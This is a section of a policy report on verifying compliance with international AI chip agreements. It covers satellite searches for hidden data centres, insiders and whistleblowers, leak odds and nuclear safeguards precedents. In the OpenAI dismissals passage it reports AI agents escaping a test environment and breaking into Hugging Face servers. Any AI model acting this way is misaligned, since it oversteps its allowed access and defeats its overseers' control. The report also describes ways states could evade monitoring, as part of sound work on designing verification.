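Cloudy days often follow one another, so some waits for a clear image would be much longer. A government might also choose a week of bad weather to bring in equipment. Customers can pay companies to point higher-resolution satellites at a particular site, for hundreds to several thousand dollars per image according to FAS. Even at $3,000 per image, a daily image for a month would cost $90,000, which a foreign government or a large newspaper could afford.

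### Searching for a hidden site

Once chips have been diverted, outsiders have to find them before they can watch them. The price of satellite images is modest for one building but becomes a serious obstacle when the search covers a whole country. FAS puts the lowest price of commercial images at about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering a country the size of Italy would cost at least $4.5 million. Searchers would also need a way to tell a data centre from other large buildings.

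Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that finding data centres in satellite images is mostly possible for sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW. The main clue is the cooling equipment. A site of this size might occupy only 2,000 square metres but need a large array of cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

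A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 can fit all its equipment in a 12-metre container. The 2,000 diverted chips in the earlier example would draw about 2 MW, so satellite images would probably not reveal them. The best chance of detecting them would be as they left the original site.

Much of the evidence for the 10 MW threshold comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies possible data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

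Four misses are too few to establish how often the program misses small sites. A program that finds half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. A perfect result on larger sites is also weak evidence if few were tested. For example, a program that misses one in five would still find all ten sites in a test about 11% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold relies on a single analysis and that intelligence services may be able to find smaller sites.

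They also assume at first that nobody is trying to hide the site. If the state does hide it, they conclude that outsiders could not rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A state might put chips in an old factory that already has cooling towers and a large electricity supply. Aluminium smelters, chip factories and paper mills also use a great deal of power day and night, so heavy electricity use would not by itself identify a data centre.

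*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspicious buildings. It also suggests checking declared data centres during construction, so that the state cannot add a hidden room and later fill it with undeclared chips. The heat and power draw of chips in such a room would mix with those of the declared site, and a satellite search for a separate building would miss them.

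A state could also divide the chips among many small sites. If it put 100,000 chips in 50 buildings with 2,000 in each, no building would reach the 10 MW threshold. But if outsiders had an independent 5% chance of finding each building, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. The state would also have to link the sites to train a model across them, although separate sites could run copies of a finished model without much communication.

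Smaller hidden sites may also become useful. At the rates of progress Barnett cites, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today could, within a year, fit in a site too small for satellites to identify reliably.

Records of chip sales can reduce the number of chips to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular company. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. This gives a rough upper limit on the size of a secret collection of chips from unknown owners. It does not cover chips that a state has diverted from a known data centre but still lists there.

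Outsiders might notice preparations earlier if the state had to build a new data centre for the chips. FAS says that most data centres take 18 to 30 months from the first plans to operation, so the state would have to begin long before it moved the chips. Satellite images might show the cleared land, electrical equipment and cooling while the building was still empty. If outsiders recognised the building's purpose, they could have more than a year to investigate. They would have much less time if the state used an existing building.

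### Estimating computing power from cooling

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, maintains a public database of large AI data centres. Researchers usually begin with company announcements, news reports and planning documents. They then use satellite images to find the site and count its cooling equipment. From the size of the equipment and the number of fans, they estimate how much heat it can remove, and use this to estimate the power available to the computers:

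IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers themselves. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights, power supplies and other equipment.

At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly matching a figure in a permit document. Elsewhere, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of figures from other evidence. For any particular site, Epoch is 80% confident that its estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the correct value.

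Analysts can make larger mistakes if they misidentify the type of cooling. Epoch first mistook the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts. Some Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside even though they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. A state could copy this design to hide a site, though Epoch expects it to become less practical as computers produce more heat in less space.

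On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites belong to companies that did not try to hide them, and Epoch says that many sites smaller than 100 MW may be missing. The coverage figure is therefore weak evidence of how likely analysts are to find a state's secret data centre. The method also estimates a site's capacity rather than its current use, because analysts can count the fans on a cooling tower but cannot tell from an ordinary photograph how fast they are turning.

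### What Ajman and Memphis showed

The two FAS case studies show how satellite images can expose a false or premature claim. In April 2025, the company Khazna said the steel structures were complete at its planned 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. A satellite image from less than three weeks earlier showed that builders had not finished the foundations. Later images suggested that the steel was only nearing completion in August.

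A few pictures made a four-month error about construction easy to see, but detecting an unlocking attempt might require much more frequent ones. FAS relied largely on free images for the Ajman study, and two of the eight it used were more than five months apart. A state could have seized the building and finished a month of technical work during that gap.

xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but aerial images from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. FAS also used images to identify a third substation and estimate its capacity at about 150 MW, which the local utility's figures later supported. Epoch's estimate for the whole site ranged much more widely, from 200 to 500 MW, compared with an expected 300 MW.

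The Memphis pictures led to action because people could count the turbines and compare the number with a public permit. Software that unlocks chips would leave nothing so simple to count. A government could also close the airspace above a data centre it had seized, which would stop aircraft and drones from taking similar pictures. It could not keep satellites from passing overhead, but it might be able to stop the companies that own them from releasing the images.

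### When governments restrict satellite images

Governments can restrict commercial images by paying for them, cutting off a customer or asking companies not to publish. In 2001, during the war in Afghanistan, the US government bought exclusive rights to pictures of the country from the Ikonos satellite, then the leading commercial source of high-resolution images.

In March 2025, the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through a US government programme. It restored access to the images the following week. Ukraine could still seek images from other suppliers, but it had lost a regular source during a war. Foreign keyholders who relied on American images to watch a data centre could lose them just as suddenly.

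A wider restriction followed in 2026 during the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. Planet Labs first delayed its images of the region by 96 hours and then by 14 days, according to The American Bazaar (2026). On 4 April, it said it would indefinitely withhold images taken since 9 March, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Planet expected the restriction to last until the end of the war.

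The US government had asked all satellite imagery companies to do the same "voluntarily", according to an email from Planet quoted by The Jerusalem Post. The satellite website KeepTrack (2026) emphasises that this was a request, not an order. Planet had said that an earlier delay was meant to stop adversaries from using images to target allied forces and civilians, the Columbia Journalism Review reports. The same reason could sound convincing if soldiers had just occupied a data centre and the government said it expected an attack.

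If confirmation depended on satellite images, a 96-hour delay would cut the time left to respond in the earlier example from six days to two. With a 14-day delay, the public would learn of the attempt eight days after it had succeeded.

Foreign suppliers would make it harder to block all satellite images of a site. SatVu is British, and the European company Airbus sells high-resolution images of sites around the world. An American president who seized a domestic data centre could ask them to withhold images but would have less power over them than over American companies. The free Sentinel-2 images would probably remain available, but a row of army trucks would be hard to recognise at 10 metres per pixel.

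## Insiders and intelligence services

A satellite image can show army trucks outside a data centre, but only somebody inside knows whether engineers are attacking the chips' locks. A credible insider could shorten both the detection and confirmation lags. Insiders and spies may also be the only people who can give warning while a state prepares in secret, before there is anything for meters or satellites to record.

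### Who would have to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, lists the people who would probably know about a violation, including the officials who order it, the engineers who carry it out, the data centre's managers and maintenance staff, suppliers, and finance and legal staff. How many of these people a state would need depends on how it gets around the locks.

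In an overt seizure, hundreds of soldiers and site employees would know about the occupation, but only the engineers, some officials and their lawyers would need to know its purpose. Unlocking the chips by hand would take many more people. Keeping 100 workbenches running day and night would take about 420 technicians, each working 40 hours a week. Grid operators might see the site's load change, but nobody would have to tell them why.

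Covert unlocking by hand would take as many technicians, plus managers willing to record the work as ordinary maintenance. A state that had found a software flaw could do without the technicians. Diversion would require staff to falsify failure records and others to load, drive and guard the lorries. Compelled licensing needs officials, lawyers, agents to threaten the keyholders, and the keyholders' own staff, but no engineers.

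Nobody has published headcounts for operations like these. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the last column assumes that AI agents let five engineers do the work of 30.

| Route | Officials and lawyers | Engineers | Others | Total | Total with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt seizure, unlocking by hand | 10 | 30 | 420 technicians | 460 | 435 |
| Covert unlocking by hand | 10 | 30 | 420 technicians, 20 site staff | 480 | 455 |
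| Covert unlocking through software | 10 | 30 | 20 site staff | 60 | 35 |
| Diversion of 2,000 chips | 10 | 30 | 20 site staff, 20 drivers and guards | 80 | 55 |
| Compelled licensing | 10 | 0 | 15 agents, 15 keyholder staff | 40 | 40 |

AI agents matter most for software attacks and secret preparation. They make little difference where people have to open thousands of casings, and none where the state only has to frighten a few keyholders. Baker and colleagues expect some human leaders and maintenance staff to remain even if AI can do all the engineering. They also suggest training the AIs that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training, but whoever did so might talk. A state whose model never had this training would avoid that risk.

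The totals may overstate how many people would understand what they were doing. A government could tell all 420 technicians that they were installing an urgent security fix, leaving perhaps 40 people who knew the truth. The technicians could still describe the work to an outsider, and a foreign keyholder would know that nobody had approved such a fix.

Engineers who can defeat a chip's defences would be harder to recruit quietly. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. Only a handful of groups do very good work on attacks, and they know one another. A team of 30 would be 15 to 30% of the US field, so colleagues would probably notice their absence. Five departures might look like ordinary job changes.

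Compromising the chips during manufacture would also involve witnesses. Someone with industry experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

### Helping insiders to speak

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest five ways for governments to encourage whistleblowers:

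- legal protection designed for the AI and technology industries
- payment for information that proves correct
- secure, anonymous ways to report
- legal support and job protection
- cooperation between countries to protect people who report across borders

The model for the proposed payments is a US programme that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information about financial misconduct. In one case, three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch received $83 million from a $415 million settlement.

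Money and anonymity do not help an employee who cannot get a message out. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state might physically or digitally stop employees from contacting the body that checks compliance. They propose regular in-person interviews.

Baker and colleagues describe how such meetings could work. They point out that encryption and anonymous browsing do not protect a person who is under video surveillance or whose computer is already compromised. The outside verifier would therefore have its own secure building near the workplace, and the agreement would require the host state to send relevant employees there periodically. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a whistleblower would not stand out by staying longer.

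During a visit, an employee could read what the state had declared about that employee's work. Representatives of both sides would supervise the computer, but neither could see the screen. The technicians who thought they were installing a security fix might then discover that the state had declared no such work. The two sides would agree in advance what employees may disclose, to protect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues also suggest offering whistleblowers asylum, and paying rewards only when other evidence confirms an allegation.

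The frequency of visits would limit how soon a warning could arrive. If each relevant employee visited once every 90 days, the 480 people involved in covert unlocking by hand would make about five visits a day. A laboratory team of ten would make one visit every nine days, if the state had admitted they were relevant. The verifier could look for missing specialists through their publications and social media. Checking everybody would be impractical at a company such as the chip manufacturer TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

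A state that had seized a data centre could cancel the visits, but the verifier would notice this as quickly as it would notice the expulsion of inspectors. A state acting covertly would more likely choose loyal employees and coach them. Baker and colleagues say this makes the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, and Wasil and colleagues list a small organisation and strict secrecy as ways to evade them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, rates such programmes as highly effective against private groups that train AI illegally but rates them low against states. One reason is that one country's programme cannot easily reach a foreign government's employees.

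These schemes would also send information to a verifier privately. If a president seized a domestic data centre, employees who wanted to alert legislators might hesitate to visit a building run by a foreign government, because the president could call them spies. A second reporting office under the legislature or the courts would partly avoid this problem.

### How long secrets last

People often assume that so many insiders could not keep a large secret for long. David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long they could. If the number of insiders, *N*, stays constant, the chance that at least one of them has exposed the secret after *t* years is

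*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

where *p* is the chance that any one person exposes it in a year, deliberately or by accident. Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People involved (upper estimate) | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The PRISM internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
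| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unreliable forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes designed the model to test claims such as a faked moon landing, which hundreds of thousands of people would have had to hide for decades. It supports the idea that such secrets eventually come out. But at the lowest leak rate, 1,000 insiders have only about a 0.04% chance of exposing a secret within five weeks, slightly longer than the 30 days left in the earlier example of a seizure. At the highest rate, the chance is about 2%.

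Soon after the model was published, a reader pointed out that some of its curves showed the chance of exposure falling over time, although a secret that has come out cannot become secret again (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). The error affected only groups whose size changes. Grimes (2016, *Correction*) replaced the formula for those groups, and the results for a constant number of insiders still stand.

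The formula for a constant group also puts an artificial cap on the chance of a leak over short periods. Its yearly rate of exposure can never exceed one, so the chance of a leak in five weeks cannot exceed about 9%, however many insiders there are and however likely each is to leak. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses weekly rates instead. This raises the five-week cap to more than 99%, but the result for 1,000 insiders at the lowest leak rate is still about 0.04%.

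The estimates of *p* are a bigger weakness. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017), the journalist Martin Robbins objects that Grimes had only three examples and guessed how many people were involved. Grimes's figure of 30,000 for PRISM counts the entire staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), but Robbins thinks hundreds or even tens might be closer. If only 30 people had known, the estimate of *p* would be about 1,000 times higher. With the weekly version of the formula, 1,000 insiders would then have roughly a 30% chance of exposing a secret within five weeks.

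Grimes deliberately chose high headcounts to get the lowest plausible leak rate. The paper's editor defended the approach on the journal's website, arguing that three estimates were better than none. But Robbins also points out that the sample contains no secrets that were kept, which would raise the estimate of *p*. Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but thinks the high headcounts more than offset it.

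There are other reasons to expect people to talk sooner about a sudden, illegal seizure. The NSA vets its employees for their ability to keep secrets, and somebody who joins an old programme may assume that lawyers have approved it. A data-centre technician who finds soldiers in the building has had no time to get used to the seizure. The technician may also believe that speaking immediately could stop it, whereas exposing a programme that has run for years can seem less urgent. The model gives every insider the same chance of talking each year, so it does not account for these differences.

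It is therefore more useful to ask how likely each insider would have to be to talk. For an even chance of a leak within five weeks, each of 1,000 insiders would need only a 0.07% chance of talking in that time (about 1 in 1,400). The required chance would be 1.1% with 60 insiders, as in the example of covert unlocking through software, and 6.7% with ten. These figures assume that insiders decide independently, but a government could silence them all at once by confiscating their phones on the first morning.

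### What past leaks suggest

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years at Israel's secret nuclear site near Dimona. He photographed the inside of the plant before leaving in 1985, but the Sunday Times did not publish his account until 5 October 1986. The newspaper had brought him to London that September and spent several weeks checking the story with nuclear experts. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome five days before publication, but the newspaper already had his photographs and testimony.

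In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without warrants. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, contacted The New York Times in spring 2004. The newspaper had a story ready before that November's presidential election but held it back after the White House argued that publication would harm national security. It published the story on 16 December 2005, shortly before one of its reporters, James Risen, was due to reveal the programme in a book.

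Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, first contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012, about five years after PRISM began. They met in Hong Kong on 3 June 2013, and The Guardian published its first story two days later. Most of the delay between first contact and publication came before the meeting, while Snowden was trying to set up secure communication and persuade journalists to take him seriously.

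These leaks concerned programmes that had been running for years, but a single act by a president can become public faster. On 25 July 2019, President Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. An intelligence official filed a formal complaint 18 days later, and the administration at first withheld it from Congress. The White House released a record of the call on 25 September, after news of the complaint had reached the press.

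| Case | From the start of the activity to publication | From the insider's first approach to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Vanunu | Decades | Several weeks |
| Warrantless wiretapping | 4 years 2 months | About 20 months |
| Snowden and PRISM | Nearly 6 years | 6 months |
| Trump's call with Ukraine's president | 62 days | 44 days |

None of these leaks would have come out in time if responders had only 30 days. Even the official who acted within three weeks used a channel that the administration could slow down. But Snowden's case shows that publication can take just two days once a journalist has convincing documents and is in the same room as the source. In the seizure example, a technician with a video of the workbenches and an existing contact at a newspaper might keep the publication lag well below the seven days allowed.

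Four famous cases are not a representative sample. People remember leaks about old and important secrets, while a leak that stops a plan in its first week may attract little attention. The sample also leaves out secrets that never came out.

### What protection the law gives

According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, ordinary US whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. They do little for an employee worried about something dangerous but legal. This was a problem for the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter about AI risks in June 2024, because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They also complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, had risked nearly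 $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the media reported it.

Employees would have to decide for themselves whether a seizure was unconstitutional while the president cited emergency powers to justify it. If the government classified the operation, telling a journalist about it could be a crime. Employment law can lead to compensation or reinstatement months after a dismissal, but it cannot keep an employee out of jail during the week when the warning matters.

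California adopted its own whistleblower protections for AI employees in September 2025. Late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened the safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who replaces servers might be the best witness to an unlocking attempt but would probably not qualify.

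Congress was still considering wider protection for AI employees in August 2026. A narrower bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, has passed the Senate, according to Rahman. It would pay people who report violations of chip export controls and let them stay anonymous. This could help reveal chips on their way to another country, but the reports would go to the Commerce Department, as under the Chip Security Act.

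The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in specified fields, and the AI Act was due to extend this protection to reports of breaches of its own rules from August 2026. Employees must normally report to their employer or a public authority first, and the authority generally has three months to respond. They can go straight to the public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. That exception would suit a fast seizure, but the directive does not override national rules on classified information. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. A Dutch keyholder's employee who revealed threats from a foreign government might therefore have better protection than one who revealed a secret order from the Dutch government.

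### The OpenAI dismissals

A recent dispute at OpenAI shows that it can be unclear what people are allowed to disclose, even when no government is trying to suppress anything. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

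Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but it gave no details (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

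The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing materials. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. They said they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from speaking openly.

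Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is correct. Employees who might have to report an unlocking attempt could still become more cautious, because they cannot be sure in advance which conversations with an outside investigator the company will accept. Sayidali and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier dismissal at OpenAI, where retaliation would be very hard to prove. By the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

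The public also heard from the researchers within about a week and a half of their dismissal. They published their letter on 8 October, and OpenAI said the next day that they had left "last week" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The researchers were free to post on social media, but employees detained in a seized data centre would not be.

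### What intelligence services could find beforehand

Foreign intelligence services can recruit officials, intercept communications and break into computers without the host state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services, and suggest that countries with weak services could rely on those of stronger partners.

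A laboratory preparing an attack in secret would probably be detected through its staff before its equipment. Universities and chip companies also use most of the tools it would need, such as lasers and ion-beam machines. Rahman expects financial intelligence to reveal purchases of AI hardware worth millions or billions of dollars by private groups, but a government that took a few sample chips from its own data centres would leave no such financial trail. The disappearance of several specialists would be harder to hide, because the best groups in the field know one another.

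In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. Specialists in chip attacks might also stop publishing, but a government could avoid this by asking them to keep publishing minor results.

Analysts who use only public sources would have trouble learning more. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined whether such sources could reveal AI systems that had escaped human control, and concluded that they could not do so alone, in real time or with high confidence, because much of the best evidence is private. Public sources would have the same limits for a laboratory that keeps its most important records on a few disconnected computers.

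Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, might reveal more about officials' plans than about engineers' work in the laboratory. Engineers can work in one building without using the internet, but officials still have to approve money, obtain legal advice and plan the seizure. Messages about which troops will guard a data centre or how to threaten a keyholder would reveal intentions that a study of chip vulnerabilities would not, because a state could say the study was meant to improve the locks, particularly if the agreement encouraged researchers to test them.

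A human source among the planners can provide the clearest warning. Ryszard Kukliński, a colonel on Poland's general staff, secretly passed military documents to the CIA for about nine years and helped to plan martial law. The CIA got him out of Poland in early November 1981, and the Polish government imposed martial law on 13 December. The United States therefore knew the plans in detail at least five weeks beforehand, but it did not warn the Polish public.

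Intelligence services can also miss very large programmes for years. In the early 1970s, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that secretly developed biological weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had such weapons but did not learn the scale of the programme until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989. Many employees knew only about their own part of the work, as the technicians in a seized data centre might.

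The chance of discovery also depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose intelligence services have a 5% chance each month of discovering a secret laboratory, and the months are independent. They would have a 71% chance of finding it during a two-year project. If AI agents shortened the project to three months, the chance would fall to 14%. A smaller team would probably reduce it further, because the services would have fewer people to recruit.

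## How quickly breaches of nuclear safeguards were noticed

States have tried to escape nuclear monitoring several times, and inspectors and governments have recorded what happened and when. The dates that matter in each case are when the state began, when anyone outside it first knew, when the public learned of it, and when the state obtained what it wanted. North Korea and Iran restricted monitoring openly, much as a government might openly seize a data centre. Iraq, Iran and Syria also built secret facilities, which is closer to covertly unlocking or diverting chips.

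### North Korea breaks the seals

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea shut down its reactor and related plants at Yongbyon. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site and monitored it with seals and cameras. The most sensitive material was the plutonium in more than 8,000 used fuel rods, which were stored in a pond.

The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2002) records almost day by day how this ended. On 12 December 2002, North Korea wrote that it would restart the plants, asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise do so itself. On 21 December, it cut most of the seals at the reactor, and the inspectors told their headquarters the same day. On 22 December, it disabled the agency's equipment at the fuel pond, and the IAEA (2002) announced this that day. By 24 December, North Korea had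 moved on to the equipment at the plant for extracting plutonium. On 27 December, it told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to go on 31 December.

North Korea's cutting of the seals was detected after a few hours, and outsiders had nine days' notice. No one needed to confirm the act, because North Korea had announced it in writing. The inspectors also brought back the cut metal seals, according to the IAEA. However, the Southeast Missourian's *N. Korea moves to restart its nuke program* reported at the time that North Korea gave an innocent reason, saying it needed the plants to produce electricity.

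North Korea later said it had finished extracting the plutonium by the end of June 2003, about 190 days after it cut the first seals. It tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006. By the timing condition used for chips, the warning was timely with about six months to spare, even if the deadline is the end of plutonium extraction rather than the bomb test.

Outsiders found it much harder to follow the work after the inspectors left. In July 2003, American officials reportedly said that sensors had detected krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when a plant extracts plutonium from used fuel. In January 2004, North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker the empty pond. The visit confirmed that the rods were gone but did not show how much plutonium North Korea had made from them. Outsiders would face the same problem after an overt seizure of a data centre.

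North Korea also had a secret programme to enrich uranium (raise the share of uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb). According to a Japanese newspaper report cited in Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2002*, South Korea told the United States the location of a facility in January 2002, based on information from a defector. The US government made its accusation public in October. The IAEA had inspectors living at Yongbyon, but it then had to write to North Korea to ask whether the accusation was true. In November 2010, Hecker became one of the first outsiders to see an enrichment plant there.

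### Iran removes the cameras

Iran accepted extra monitoring under a 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear programme. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped meeting its commitments. From February 2021, the extra cameras continued recording, but Iran kept the footage. It let the IAEA service the equipment every three months and store the data under seal in Iran, so that inspectors could study it if the agreement was revived.

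On 8 June 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it would remove this equipment, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). Iran's nuclear agency announced publicly the same day that it would turn off some of the devices, according to Press TV's *Iran to turn off IAEA surveillance cameras operating outside safeguards agreement* (2022). IAEA inspectors began taking the cameras down on 9 June, at Iran's request. The announcement concerned 27 cameras, and "forty-something" others stayed in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022).

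Everyone therefore knew about the removal at once, but the inspectors had already been unable to see the recordings for more than 15 months. An incident at a workshop in Karaj in June 2021 had shown the weakness of this arrangement when it damaged some of the IAEA's equipment and destroyed data. Iran did not let the agency install replacement cameras until December, and the IAEA could not be certain that the workshop had made no parts in between for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. A camera in a data centre would be equally unhelpful if its recordings stayed locked in the building.

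Whether Iran had broken any rule was also open to dispute. The 27 cameras went beyond what its basic safeguards agreement required, and Iran called the extra measures voluntary. A chip agreement could avoid this argument by making every camera and meter compulsory from the start.

### Iran since June 2025

The next loss of access began with military attacks rather than an Iranian decision, but as in 2022, the world knew immediately. Israel attacked several of Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA stopped its inspections on 13 June for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

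Iran then restored some access and later withdrew it. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August, and in September the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections more widely. The IAEA (2025) reported that by 19 November its inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged. On 20 November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026, and all inspections stopped until a visit to Bushehr in early June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

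The most worrying gap concerns Iran's uranium. When the attacks began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60%, which would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency aims to check such material every month, and it reminded Iran on 30 July 2025 that a check was overdue. By December 2026, nearly 18 months had passed without a check, and the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

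Satellite images have only partly made up for the lack of inspections. In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that images showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran repeated its earlier position that the attacks had made normal inspections legally untenable and impracticable.

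Inspectors know even less about a new enrichment plant. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, but the attacks prevented the visit the agency had planned for the next day. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believed it was in the same tunnels.

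Inspectors visited only one Iranian site, Bushehr, in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". At the end of the month, Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack while the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026).

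A host state could use a real emergency at a data centre in the same way. If a fire or an attack forced inspectors to leave, nobody could call their departure a breach. The breach would come later, when the state kept finding reasons not to let them back. There might be no clear point at which to raise the alarm.

### Programmes that inspectors did not see

Iraq began its secret enrichment programme around 1982, after Israel bombed its reactor at the Tuwaitha research centre. The IAEA kept inspecting Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material in order. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha too, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Western governments suspected Iraq wanted a bomb, but did not know it was building large electromagnetic enrichment machines until a defector described them after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors photographed the machines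 on lorries that June, and Iraq admitted the programme in July.

In August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. This is an even closer parallel to secret work on sample chips, because engineers could prepare the equipment for extracting the uranium without touching the fuel. Inspectors checked the fuel in November 1990 and correctly found that all of it was there, but their check could not reveal that Iraq was preparing to take it. The war stopped the project, and inspectors learned of it only in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

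Iran began building its enrichment plant at Natanz in about 2000 or 2001. An Iranian opposition group revealed the site at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002, though American intelligence had reportedly found it earlier. The group described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel. About four months later, in December, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, used satellite images to identify it as a probable enrichment plant. The IAEA's director general visited in February 2003. Natanz first enriched uranium to the level used in power reactors in April 2006.

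The older safeguards rule helped Iran keep Natanz secret. It required a state to describe a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report. A chip agreement with a similar rule would let a state legally build and power an undeclared data centre and announce it shortly before the chips arrived.

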